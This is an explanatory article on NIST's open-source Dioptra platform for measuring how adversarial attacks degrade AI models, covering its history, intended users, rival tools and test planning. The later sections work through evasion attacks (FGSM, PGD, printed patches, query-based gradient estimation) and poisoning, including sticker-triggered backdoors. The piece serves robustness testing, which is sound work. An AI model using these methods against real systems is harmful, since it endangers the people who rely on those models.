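# Dioptra: NIST's open-source platform for testing AI models against adversarial attacks

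## What Dioptra is and where it came from

Dioptra is free, open-source software for testing AI models, mainly for measuring how much attacks worsen their performance. It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. A user installs Dioptra on a laptop or server and supplies a model, test data and code for one or more attacks. Dioptra then returns performance figures and a record of how the test produced them.

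A model that reads traffic signs takes a photograph and outputs a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". Its developer might report that it labels 96% of test photographs correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how the model performs when somebody sticks a printed patch on a stop sign. A buyer can test this with a Dioptra run that loads the model, scores it on 1,000 ordinary photographs, adds the patch to the same photographs, scores the model again, and saves both results with the settings that produced them.

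Suppose the model gets 960 of 1,000 photographs right without the patch and 410 with it. Its clean accuracy, the share it gets right without an attack, is 96%, and its accuracy under this attack is 41%. The buyer then tries another attack and finds that the model gets only 350 photographs right under both attacks. Its robust accuracy, the share it gets right under every attack tried, is 35%. Further attacks can lower that figure but never raise it, so it means little without a list of the attacks tried.

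A competent programmer could do this much with a short script, but the number of cases grows quickly. Five attacks, four defences, three model designs and two datasets make 120 combinations, and a defence that works in one may fail in another. NIST's *Motivation* page in the Dioptra documentation gives this growth as the main reason for having a platform. Users can swap one dataset, model or evaluation for another, and Dioptra keeps track of what they ran. NIST first built it for image classifiers, though SC Media, a cybersecurity trade outlet, reported in 2024 that users could adapt it to other models, such as speech recognisers.

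### The attacks it tests

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or queries, meant to make it fail or leak information. The main example in Dioptra's documentation is drawn from attacks on predictive AI, which covers models that output a label, score or forecast, as the sign reader does. NIST divides attacks on predictive AI into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Generative AI, which outputs text, images or actions, is vulnerable to additional kinds of attack, such as instructions hidden in a document that a chatbot reads.

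Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. The patch on the stop sign is an evasion attack that anyone can see. Attackers can also spread faint noise across an image, which a person will hardly notice but which changes the model's answer.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, or the model during training, so that the model learns something false or hidden. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the July 2024 NIST announcement that brought Dioptra to wide notice, gives the example of bad training data that lead a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The model can make this mistake even when the signs on the road are unaltered. Testers who study poisoning therefore have to examine the training stage, typically by training one copy of the model on clean data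 and another on tampered data and comparing the two.

Privacy attacks, which NIST also calls oracle attacks, work through queries. An attacker sends the sign reader many photographs and studies its answers, and may learn whether a particular photograph was in the training set or collect enough information to build a copy of the model. These attacks may not reduce the model's accuracy, so the tester needs another measure, such as how often the attacker correctly guesses which photographs were in the training set.

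The division of attacks into evasion, poisoning and oracle is older than the software. It appeared in a draft taxonomy that NIST issued in 2019, Internal Report 8269 (NISTIR 8269). The testbed followed that taxonomy, according to a July 2022 Nextgov news report, *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*. Dioptra's documentation now cites a later taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, for these classes.

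NIST released a draft successor to that edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), written with Apostol Vassilev of NIST and three co-authors from outside the agency, builds on the AI 100-2 series under a new number, Special Publication 2400-102. In a bulletin of the same day, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, and mentions a new index of such attacks. The draft's keywords still include evasion, data poisoning and privacy breach, and now also "abuse". Since the editions differ in scope, a test report that borrows its attack classes from NIST should name the edition.

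### The Measure function

NIST also places Dioptra within its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out where and how it will use a system and what could go wrong there. Under Measure, it analyses, tests and tracks those risks, using numbers where it can and qualitative judgement where it can't. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

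For the sign-reading model, someone notes under Map that vandals put stickers on signs. Testing under Measure produces the 35% score. People decide under Manage whether a car may rely on a model with that score, a decision no test run can settle.

NIST's *Dioptra*, the description that accompanies version 1.1.0, presents the software as support for the Measure function. It also repeats the framework's list of what makes AI trustworthy: security and resilience, safety, validity and reliability, privacy protection, fairness (including the management of harmful bias), transparency, explainability, and accountability. This list covers much more than resistance to attacks. Evasion and poisoning tests mostly assess security and resilience, while privacy attacks mostly assess whether a system protects the people in its training data. Users who want to assess fairness or explainability have to bring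 or write an evaluation for it.

### From testbed to version 1.1.0

Dioptra began at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory where NIST works with private companies. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular testbed for comparing attacks and defences, and includes user guidance, tutorials and examples. NIST's record of the documentation is dated 14 June 2021.

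Much of the work came from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, a data record from July 2024, lists fifteen authors, eleven at MITRE and four at NIST. One of the four, computer scientist Harold Booth, is the project's contact person. He presented Dioptra in July 2022, when the NCCoE showed a first iteration to the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which advises the government. Nextgov quotes him advising prospective users that there are plenty of metrics and that they should think about which ones fit the system they plan to deploy.

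Version 1.0.0 followed on 26 July 2024. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development had started in 2022 and that the software had remained an alpha, an early version for trial use, until that July. Some of the press called 1.0.0 a re-release. Inside Telecom's *NISIT’S Dioptra Tool to Assess AI Systems’ Cybersecurity Threat Detection*, for example, reported that NIST had "re-released" a tool first available in 2022. That word is a little misleading because, although people could get Dioptra before 2024, 1.0.0 was the first version that NIST treated as finished enough to release.

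The spokesperson named three main additions since the alpha:

- a web interface, so that a user can set up and start tests in a browser;
- user authentication, so that people log in under their own accounts;
- provenance tracking, which records every element of an experiment (through stored snapshots, among other means) so that somebody else can repeat the test and check the result.

The last of these matters most to anyone judging a test that someone else ran. The login feature did not come with access controls, which would limit what each user can see or change. NIST described these controls as "coming soon" in 2024, and the description of version 1.1.0 does too.

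Dioptra 1.1.0 appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public archive of installable Python software, on 19 February 2026. PyPI (2026) listed no newer version in late May. No later release is known to have been announced since August 2026, but readers can check the project's GitHub page before installing.

Two sets of dates can mislead anyone who tries to date a test by its Dioptra version. PyPI dates versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 to 17 January 2026, but that is when the developers uploaded them there, and 1.0.0 was by then almost eighteen months old. NIST's data record also has a "1.0.0" and a "1.0.1", dated 5 and 24 July 2024, but these numbers appear to count editions of the record, not the software, since the note on the latter reads "metadata update".

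NIST has also broadened its description of Dioptra's purpose. In 2021 Booth and colleagues described security evaluations in which researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. The current documentation uses nearly the same sentence but drops the word "security" and replaces "attacks, and defenses" with "evaluations". On PyPI, the one-line summary of version 1.0.0 was about machine learning security researchers, while the summary of 1.1.0 is about the trustworthy characteristics of AI in general. However, the documentation still uses attacks on predictive models to explain why the platform is needed.

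### The executive order, and a change of wording

NIST timed the 2024 release to Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden had signed 270 days earlier, on 30 October 2023. It released Dioptra on 26 July 2024 with four other products, including draft guidance on keeping powerful general-purpose models from misuse. NIST wrote in its announcement that Dioptra responded to section 4.1 (ii) (B) of the order, which required the agency to help with model testing.

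The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal the order, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This seems to have changed little for Dioptra. The project was more than two years old when Biden signed the order, so its existence never depended on it. NIST updated the July 2024 announcement on 6 February 2025 but left the reference to section 4.1 in place, and it released version 1.1.0 of the software a year later. The revocation did remove the legal instruction that NIST had cited for the work, and it may have affected staff or funding in ways that nobody has made public. No known statement from NIST links any change in the software to the revocation.

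One sentence in the project's description changed under the new administration. In the July 2024 data record, Dioptra helps users "assess, analyze, and track identified AI risks". With version 1.1.0, NIST changed the ending to "identified AI potential benefits and negative consequences" without giving a reason.

The new wording may only bring Dioptra's description closer to the AI Risk Management Framework, which Dioptra supports. The framework has recognised since 2023 that the impacts of an AI system can be positive as well as negative. The timing also fits a political explanation, since in May 2026 NIST removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency, and cited new goals that include innovation and adoption. The change makes no visible difference to somebody running a test, because the intended uses and key properties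 are word for word the same in both descriptions.

### The names of NIST's AI centre

Dioptra is easy to confuse with the work of another part of NIST, the centre that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The centre has had three names, which makes confusion more likely.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, presented the change as a turn away from regulation. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes its statement that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The department still wanted the centre to keep commercial systems secure by national security standards and to review foreign systems. NIST also renamed its AI consortium, and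 MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes that this change also removed the word "safety".

The present name comes from an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, but agencies need not revise older regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

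Until Congress defines the new term, it covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. A federal document from after September 2026 may therefore call a traffic-sign classifier an "SI system", even though most writing on AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human.

NIST adopted the new term quickly but not completely. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move.

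Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), dated 8 November, reports that CAISI has no permanent leader, has a budget of $10 million a year, and no longer publishes its research. This is weak evidence about Dioptra's prospects, because the testbed came from the NCCoE, part of the Information Technology Laboratory. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the laboratory and CAISI as separate parts of its AI work.

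Dioptra can also be confused with NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, which launched in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes that programme as a sequestered testing environment. Developers submit a model, and NIST scores it on withheld data so that nobody can train on the test. With Dioptra, users run the software themselves, choose the data and the attacks, and are responsible for the results.

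## Who Dioptra is for, and when to choose it

NIST lists six uses for Dioptra: testing by a model's developer, testing by a buyer or evaluation laboratory, testing by an auditor, research, evaluation challenges, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. NIST describes each use in one line in the description of version 1.1.0 and doesn't specify what access to the model it requires. The access needed depends on how the attacks work, and it often determines which tests a user can run.

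### What access allows

A tester with query access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but can't look inside it. Black-box attacks need only this access, while white-box attacks also use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack, shows why access to a model's weights helps. The tester uses the weights to compute whether lightening or darkening each pixel of a photograph would increase the model's error, then changes each pixel's value by a small fixed amount in the direction that does. Without the weights, the tester has to search for harmful changes by trial and error, which takes many more queries and can miss them. *AI-Compass* (2024), a paper on another testing tool, calls white-box attacks an ideal way to evaluate robustness.

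A poisoning test needs the training data as well as the weights, because the tester has to retrain the model on a tampered version of that data. A buyer who has the finished sign reader but not its training photographs can't do this. The buyer could train a similar model on tampered public photographs, but the result would describe that model rather than the one they bought.

A tester can carry out privacy attacks using only queries to the model, but can't always score them that way. Queries are enough to score an attack that copies the model, because the tester can compare the copy's answers with the original's. To score an attack that guesses which photographs were in the training set, the tester also needs a list of photographs that were in it and some that weren't.

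### The six uses

**Developers.** NIST calls a developer's tests of its own model first-party testing and suggests doing them throughout development. The developer has the weights, training data and training code, so it can run every kind of test. It needs one or more people to write the Python code that connects the model to the attacks and to keep Dioptra running. The sign reader's developer could relabel 1% of its stop-sign photographs as speed limit signs, retrain the model, and repeat this at 5%. It would then know how much of this tampering the training process tolerates and whether filtering the training data helps. But the developer picks the attacks and benefits from a good score, so outsiders should treat its results as unconfirmed until someone else repeats the tests.

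**Buyers and evaluation laboratories.** Second-party testing takes place during a purchase or in an evaluation laboratory. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* quotes NIST's view that Dioptra could help government agencies and small to medium-sized businesses check developers' claims. Whether the vendor hands over the model file or sells only queries, the buyer can check if the advertised 96% accuracy holds on photographs of its own roads, and how far accuracy falls under the attacks the buyer tries.

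Staffing may be the harder problem for a small business. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, Dioptra's documentation and demos can help people with little programming experience. But running a finished demo is much easier than connecting a vendor's model to an attack. An evaluation laboratory is more likely to have the staff, and a vendor may trust it with a model's weights under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory still can't test poisoning unless the developer also provides the training data and code.

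Buyers comparing vendors should run the same black-box attacks on each model and report any white-box results separately. If one vendor supplies its model's weights and another allows only queries, white-box attacks will probably make the first vendor's model look worse, even if the two are equally robust.

**Auditors.** Third-party testing serves audits and compliance checks. An auditor needs the model's weights and the developer's test records, plus the training data if the audit covers poisoning. The auditor can then repeat the developer's tests and try attacks the developer left out, which takes expertise in attacks and knowledge of the relevant rule or standard. The results can show whether the reported figures are repeatable. The auditor can also compare those figures with a required score, which has to come from a regulation, standard or contract.

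Dioptra's stored snapshots help with such a check, but it lacks access controls, so a developer who gives the auditor a login to its own installation can't limit what the auditor sees or changes there. A separate installation is safer for both. In 2022, NIST also thought that consumers might eventually use the testbed to verify others' assessments of a product, Nextgov reported. They would need the same records as an auditor, and few vendors publish those.

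**Researchers** usually work with public datasets and models they have trained themselves, so access is rarely a problem. They need programming skills and enough computing power for many runs. They can test whether a defence that works on one dataset or model design also works on others, but the results apply only to the defence, not to any product that uses it. The NCCoE said in an invitation to a talk on Dioptra that users could easily add measurements of characteristics other than security and resilience, though someone has to write the code for them.

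**Evaluation challenges.** In a challenge, participants compete with attacks or defences, using the same models and resources from the organiser. The rules determine what they can access, so the organiser might publish the weights, for example, but withhold the test photographs. The organiser needs staff to run the server and check submissions, which are programs and could do damage. The challenge ranks participants under equal conditions, and the ranking is valid for the models and data used. Because Dioptra lacks access controls, participants who shared one installation might be able to see each other's work or the withheld photographs. The organiser would do better to collect the submissions and run them itself, much as NIST scores submitted models in its AI Technology Evaluation programme.

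**Red teams.** NIST intends Dioptra to give red teams access to models and resources in a controlled environment. How much access a team gets depends on the scenario. A team playing an outsider can query the model, while one playing a dishonest employee may also get weights and training data. This use takes the most skill, since a good red team invents attacks as well as running known ones. Dioptra can record what the team runs on the platform, but not what it does on its own laptops. A successful attack shows a real weakness under those conditions, but a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't find one with the time and access it had.

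### Permission to test someone else's model

A buyer or auditor may be technically able to attack a model but have no right to do so. Pillsbury's *AI Testing*, a law firm's note on Dioptra, recommends that users first read their contract for restrictions on testing software, and that they make sure a test doesn't disrupt the AI service or break its acceptable-use policy. It also suggests considering running the testing tool locally, to avoid sharing the model with a third party.

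Black-box attacks on a hosted service can require a very large number of queries, which may slow the service or look like a real attack to the vendor. The contract may also forbid copying the model, even as a test. Testers can reduce both risks by getting written permission that names the attacks, the number of queries and the dates.

Dioptra's record-keeping can also conflict with the buyer's licence, a problem Pillsbury doesn't discuss. A job, one run of a test with fixed settings, can save models and attacked images to disk as artifacts. If the licence requires the buyer to delete all copies after the evaluation, the buyer may have to delete what others would need to repeat it. It is best to agree beforehand on what the tester may keep.

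Dioptra's own licence is less of a concern. In the United States, copyright doesn't cover the parts that NIST's employees wrote. NIST offers any rights it does hold under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which allows reuse, including commercial reuse, with credit. None of this gives the user rights over the model under test.

### A library of attacks and a platform for tests

Programmers can also attack a model without Dioptra by calling functions from a library in their own script. The best-known library for this is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). A script that uses ART loads the sign reader, wraps it in a form that ART's attacks can handle, creates the attacked photographs and counts the correct answers. The programmer decides what to save. If the script only prints "41%", nobody can later work out which patch, photographs or version of the model produced that figure.

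A platform runs the tests and also keeps the records. NIST's *Dioptra Overview* describes Dioptra as a "microservice-based environment", which means that several programs run side by side and divide the work. A test goes through these steps:

1. The user registers each step of the test as a plugin task, a reusable Python function. One task might load the photographs and another might add the patch.
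2. The user chains the tasks into an entrypoint, a reusable workflow with settings that can vary, such as the size of the patch.
3. The user chooses values for the settings and submits a job.
4. The job waits in a queue until a worker, the software container that executes jobs, picks it up.
5. Dioptra stores the results with the job's settings and snapshots of the resources it used.

To try a larger patch, the user submits the same entrypoint with a different value. A colleague can look up both jobs in a browser.

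Users can combine Dioptra with ART, because Dioptra's plugin system can import existing Python packages. ART provides the attacks, and Dioptra runs and records them. However, Dioptra requires users to install and maintain several services, which a script doesn't need.

### How Dioptra compares with other tools

According to NIST's overview, the *Motivation* page compares Dioptra with other tools, but that page doesn't contain a comparison. The closest alternatives are ART, two tools that build on it, and a testbed for the energy sector.

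ART began at IBM Research and is now a project of the Linux Foundation AI & Data Foundation. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, for models that work with images, tables, audio or video. HEART, part of the US defence department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), is a selection from ART for people who test AI for the department. According to JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*, it follows the MAITE protocols, which let testers combine it with other JATIC tools, and it includes an app for people who write little code.

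Armory came out of GARD, a programme on defending AI against deception run by the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes Armory as a testbed for researchers who need repeatable evaluations, so its purpose is close to Dioptra's. The same source lists MITRE, one of Dioptra's main contributors, among the organisations in GARD.

Mjölnir differs from the others because users upload their models to it. They can then run adversarial tests to see how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or leak data, and compare several models, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The testbed is for utilities, grid operators, their suppliers, research institutions and "other qualified organizations".

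| Tool | What it supplies | Who runs it | What it records | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | A platform for tests; users bring the model, data and attack code | The user, on a laptop or server | Inputs, settings and results of jobs, with snapshots | Active: version 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| ART | A library of attacks and defences | The user, from a Python script | Whatever the script saves | Slow: latest known release July 2025 |
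| HEART | A selection from ART, with guides and an app | The user, typically a US defence tester | Metadata about the assessment | Unverified |
| Armory | A library for evaluations that use ART | The user, inside a Python application | All parameters and metrics | Probably dormant: latest known release June 2024 |
| Mjölnir | A hosted testbed with ready-made attacks | Energy-sector users, on a platform at Lawrence Livermore | Not public | Active: launched April 2026, extended July 2026 |

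HEART and Armory both rely on ART for their attacks, and Dioptra can import it. The choice among these tools therefore affects how much of a test is recorded more than which attacks a tester can run. Armory's record-keeping is the closest to Dioptra's. Its developer, Two Six Labs (2023), states that Armory logs all parameters and metrics to MLflow, a common tool for tracking experiments. Dioptra also uses MLflow, but adds the snapshots, the queue and the web interface.

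ART's version 1.20.1 dates from July 2025, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the latest in June 2026. Some development continued after that release. OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* puts the last code update about 180 days before 9 June 2026, in December 2025.

ART also has a known security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, versions up to 1.20.1 can run an attacker's code when they load a malicious model file. The flaw is in a component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning in stages, so a script that only calls ART's attacks may never run it. But buyers and auditors regularly load other people's model files, whichever tool they use, and they should do so on an isolated machine.

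Armory exists in two versions. The original, now called GARD-Armory, is reserved for participants in GARD, according to a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The notice directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library, which it describes as "under active development". However, the latest release that Ecosyste.ms lists for armory-library is from 26 June 2024, so it is worth checking its GitHub page for recent activity before starting a new project with it.

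HEART's introduction has no release date, so prospective users should ask JATIC whether the tool is still maintained. Mjölnir is clearly active. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, an extension for language models and AI agents in power systems.

### Evidence that others use Dioptra

There is little public evidence that anyone outside NIST and MITRE uses Dioptra. Three searches of research preprints, one general web search and one news search found no named outside user. These searches weren't exhaustive, and none included the names of particular agencies or challenges. Organisations also have good reasons not to publish security tests of their own models, so some may use Dioptra privately.

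The OECD keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, where users can describe how they have used a tool. In April 2026, the entry for Dioptra had no use cases. This is weak evidence that few people use the software, since users gain little from submitting a use case.

Dioptra has attracted some interest on GitHub, where NIST publishes the code. In June 2024, just before version 1.0.0, the project had 14 forks, which are copies of the code that people make under their own accounts. By 13 November, it had 33 forks and 225 stars, which are users' bookmarks. ART has about 6,000 stars. Stars don't measure use, but the gap suggests that someone who gets stuck will find far more people to ask about ART than about Dioptra.

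The June 2024 copy of the page also lists 20 open issues, which are bug reports and planned changes. Three of Dioptra's authors opened all of them. A tool with many outside users would normally get reports from some of them, though this list predates the first full release. By May 2026, NIST's repository had reached 1,019 commits, or saved changes to the code, which is good evidence of continuing development but doesn't show who uses Dioptra.

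Pillsbury argues that NIST can likely be viewed as the source of the industry standard for AI, and the agency's name may make a Dioptra result easier to defend in a dispute. But an auditor or regulator may not know the software or accept its output, so it is safer for a buyer to ask them before the test.

### Choosing a tool

Someone with a model to test can settle the choice in this order:

1. **Check the right to test.** If the model belongs to someone else, read the contract and get written permission for the attacks. Don't start without it.
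2. **List the access.** With queries alone, plan black-box evasion tests and perhaps an attempt to copy the model. Add white-box attacks if the weights are available. Leave out poisoning unless the training data and code are available too.
3. **Check the type of model.** For a chatbot or an agent, look first at tools made for language models, such as Inspect. Dioptra's documentation is strongest on predictive models.
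4. **Use a plain script with ART if the test is small.** It is enough when one person tests one or two models with a handful of attacks and nobody else has to repeat the work. Save the settings, software versions, random seeds and attacked images with the score.
5. **Use Dioptra if the test is large or others must check it.** It is worth the trouble when the combinations run into the dozens, several people share the work, or an auditor will want to rerun it. Somebody has to be available to maintain the installation.
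6. **Consider the specialised tools.** A tester for the US defence department should look at HEART, and an energy company that may share its model can ask about Mjölnir. If the licence forbids uploading the model to an outside platform, Mjölnir is ruled out and Dioptra on the company's own server is the better choice. Armory mainly makes sense for repeating earlier work that used it.

A team unsure whether its test will grow can start with the script. If the team writes each step as a separate Python function, it can later register those functions as Dioptra plugin tasks with little rewriting.

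## Planning a test: attacks, defences and measurements

Before running a test in Dioptra, the tester has to decide which attackers to consider, which attacks to run and what to measure. According to Nextgov's report of Harold Booth's July 2022 talk, *Artificial Intelligence Security Metrics and Threats*, NIST recommended that testers first state their assumptions about threats and deployment, then pick the relevant attacks, build the experiments, and choose metrics for the gravest risks. NIST also wanted testers to ask whether the system needs machine learning at all.

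### Threat and deployment assumptions

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Hamin and colleagues classify attackers by whether they want to make a model useless to everyone, get a wrong answer that suits them, or obtain private information about the model or its training data. An attacker may be able to send queries or to alter inputs, training data, labels, weights or source code.

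In the strictest sense, a white-box attacker knows the model's weights, architecture (internal design) and training data, as well as any defence in place. A black-box attacker can do little more than query the model. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to find out how bad the worst case is. A developer also can't count on the weights staying secret for a product's whole life.

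Deployment assumptions describe the conditions in which the model will operate. For the sign reader, they include the distance and light at which the camera sees a sign, any processing of the image before it reaches the model, and whether the developer keeps retraining on new photographs. Retraining matters a great deal for poisoning. Hamin and colleagues describe three real cases in which attackers fed bad data to a system that kept learning after its release: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal.

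A buyer of the sign reader might list two possible attackers. The first is a vandal with a printer who wants cars to miss stop signs. The vandal has never seen the model and can cover at most a tenth of a sign. The second is a dishonest contractor who supplies some of the photographs for the yearly retraining and wants a hidden way to fool the finished model. The camera sees signs from 5 to 40 metres away, by day and night.

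The vandal could use printed patches and the contractor could poison the training data, so both attacks are worth testing. Neither attacker can alter individual pixels in the camera's digital image, so faint noise isn't a realistic threat here. Testers usually run noise attacks anyway, because they take little compute and show how close a model is to making mistakes.

Real attackers may also use cruder methods than researchers expect. Hamin and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. A test plan for the sign reader should therefore include signs that are muddy, taped or partly covered.

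### Evasion attacks

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model puts less confidence in the correct label. The training program computes how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights to lower it. In a white-box evasion attack, the attacker uses the same method to compute how each pixel of the photograph affects the loss, then changes the pixels, not the weights, to raise it.

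The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise for a small increase in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used only its sign. As a formula, their fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in the previous section, is:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original photograph and x' the attacked one. The sign is +1 where brightening a pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. The attacker chooses ε, the size of the change to every pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Any pixel that ends up below 0 is set to 0, and any above 1 is set to 1.

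In this version, any wrong answer counts as a success. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", the attacker computes the loss for that label and lowers it, so the plus sign becomes a minus. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms.

A classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "stop" and a negative score means "speed limit". The photograph shows a stop sign, so the loss rises when the score falls. The attacker therefore subtracts ε = 0.1 from each input that has a positive weight and adds 0.1 to each input that has a negative weight.

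| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Original value | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Sign of the gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Attacked value | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.15 = −0.15 |

The score drops by 0.35 and the label flips to "speed limit". The drop equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), so any ε above 0.2 / 3.5, or about 0.057, would have flipped it.

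The same arithmetic explains why faint noise can fool a model that processes large images. With 10,000 inputs and weights all of size 1, an ε of only 0.001 shifts the score by 10, because every small change moves the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have this weakness too.

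In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. A neural network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong at the same ε. That is a large ε, but people could still read the digits.

**Projected gradient descent.** For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change that ε allows. For a neural network it often doesn't, because the gradient changes as the image changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

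xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection P moves any pixel that differs by more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps all pixels between 0 and 1. The attacker can start from the original photograph or from a random point within ε of it.

On the three-input classifier, PGD with α = 0.025 reaches FGSM's result after four steps and stays there because the gradient's sign never changes. On a neural network, PGD can find damaging images that FGSM misses. HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* demonstrates PGD on ten drone photographs with ε = 0.1. Accuracy falls from 80% to 0%, though ten images are too few for a reliable measurement.

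Madry and colleagues developed PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran the attack from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar levels of loss. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they took this as evidence that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. This makes PGD a sensible default for a white-box test, though such an experiment can't prove that no stronger attack exists.

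**The printed patch.** To make a patch, the attacker runs the same kind of steps but changes only the pixels inside a chosen area, where large changes are allowed. SecML-Torch's guide *Adversarial Patch Attacks* changes about 5% of an image, around a car's number plate, and the model no longer recognises a sports car. The guide sets ε, the limit on each pixel's change, to 0.8 but takes only ten steps of 0.01, so no pixel should change by more than 0.1. A test plan should therefore list the number and size of the steps along with ε.

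A patch optimised for one photograph may fail on others, but an attacker needs one that works as the car approaches. The tester can optimise a single patch over many photographs, placing it at random sizes and angles, to raise the model's average loss. This method is called expectation over transformation. Printing and sunlight also change the patch's colours, so the tester should photograph the printed patch on a real sign before drawing conclusions about roads.

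**Black-box evasion.** An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from queries. Raising input 1 of the small classifier from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22, a slope of 2. The full estimate takes four queries, one for the original and one for a change to each input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so practical attacks use more efficient methods. Hamin and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes.

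The vandal can't query the model, but can train a similar one on public photographs, make a patch that fools it, and hope the patch also fools the car. Attacks often transfer between models this way. A buyer with only query access can run the same test, and the result fits the vandal's threat model better than a white-box result does.

### Poisoning attacks

In label flipping, the attacker changes labels in the training set but not the photographs. Ruining a whole model this way may require a large share of the labels to be wrong, and the damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. An attacker who wants the model to misread one sign can add a few wrongly labelled photographs of it. That damage is much harder to notice because overall accuracy hardly changes.

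A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present. The contractor could put a small yellow sticker on some photographs of stop signs and label them "speed limit", so that the model learns to associate the sticker with that label. The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly, so the attack stays hidden until somebody puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign. In clean-label versions, the poisoned photographs keep their correct labels, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong, but these versions usually need more poisoned photographs.

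To measure a backdoor, testers need both the poisoned model's clean accuracy and its trigger success rate. The trigger success rate is how often the model assigns the attacker's label to test photographs with the trigger, excluding photographs for which that label is correct.

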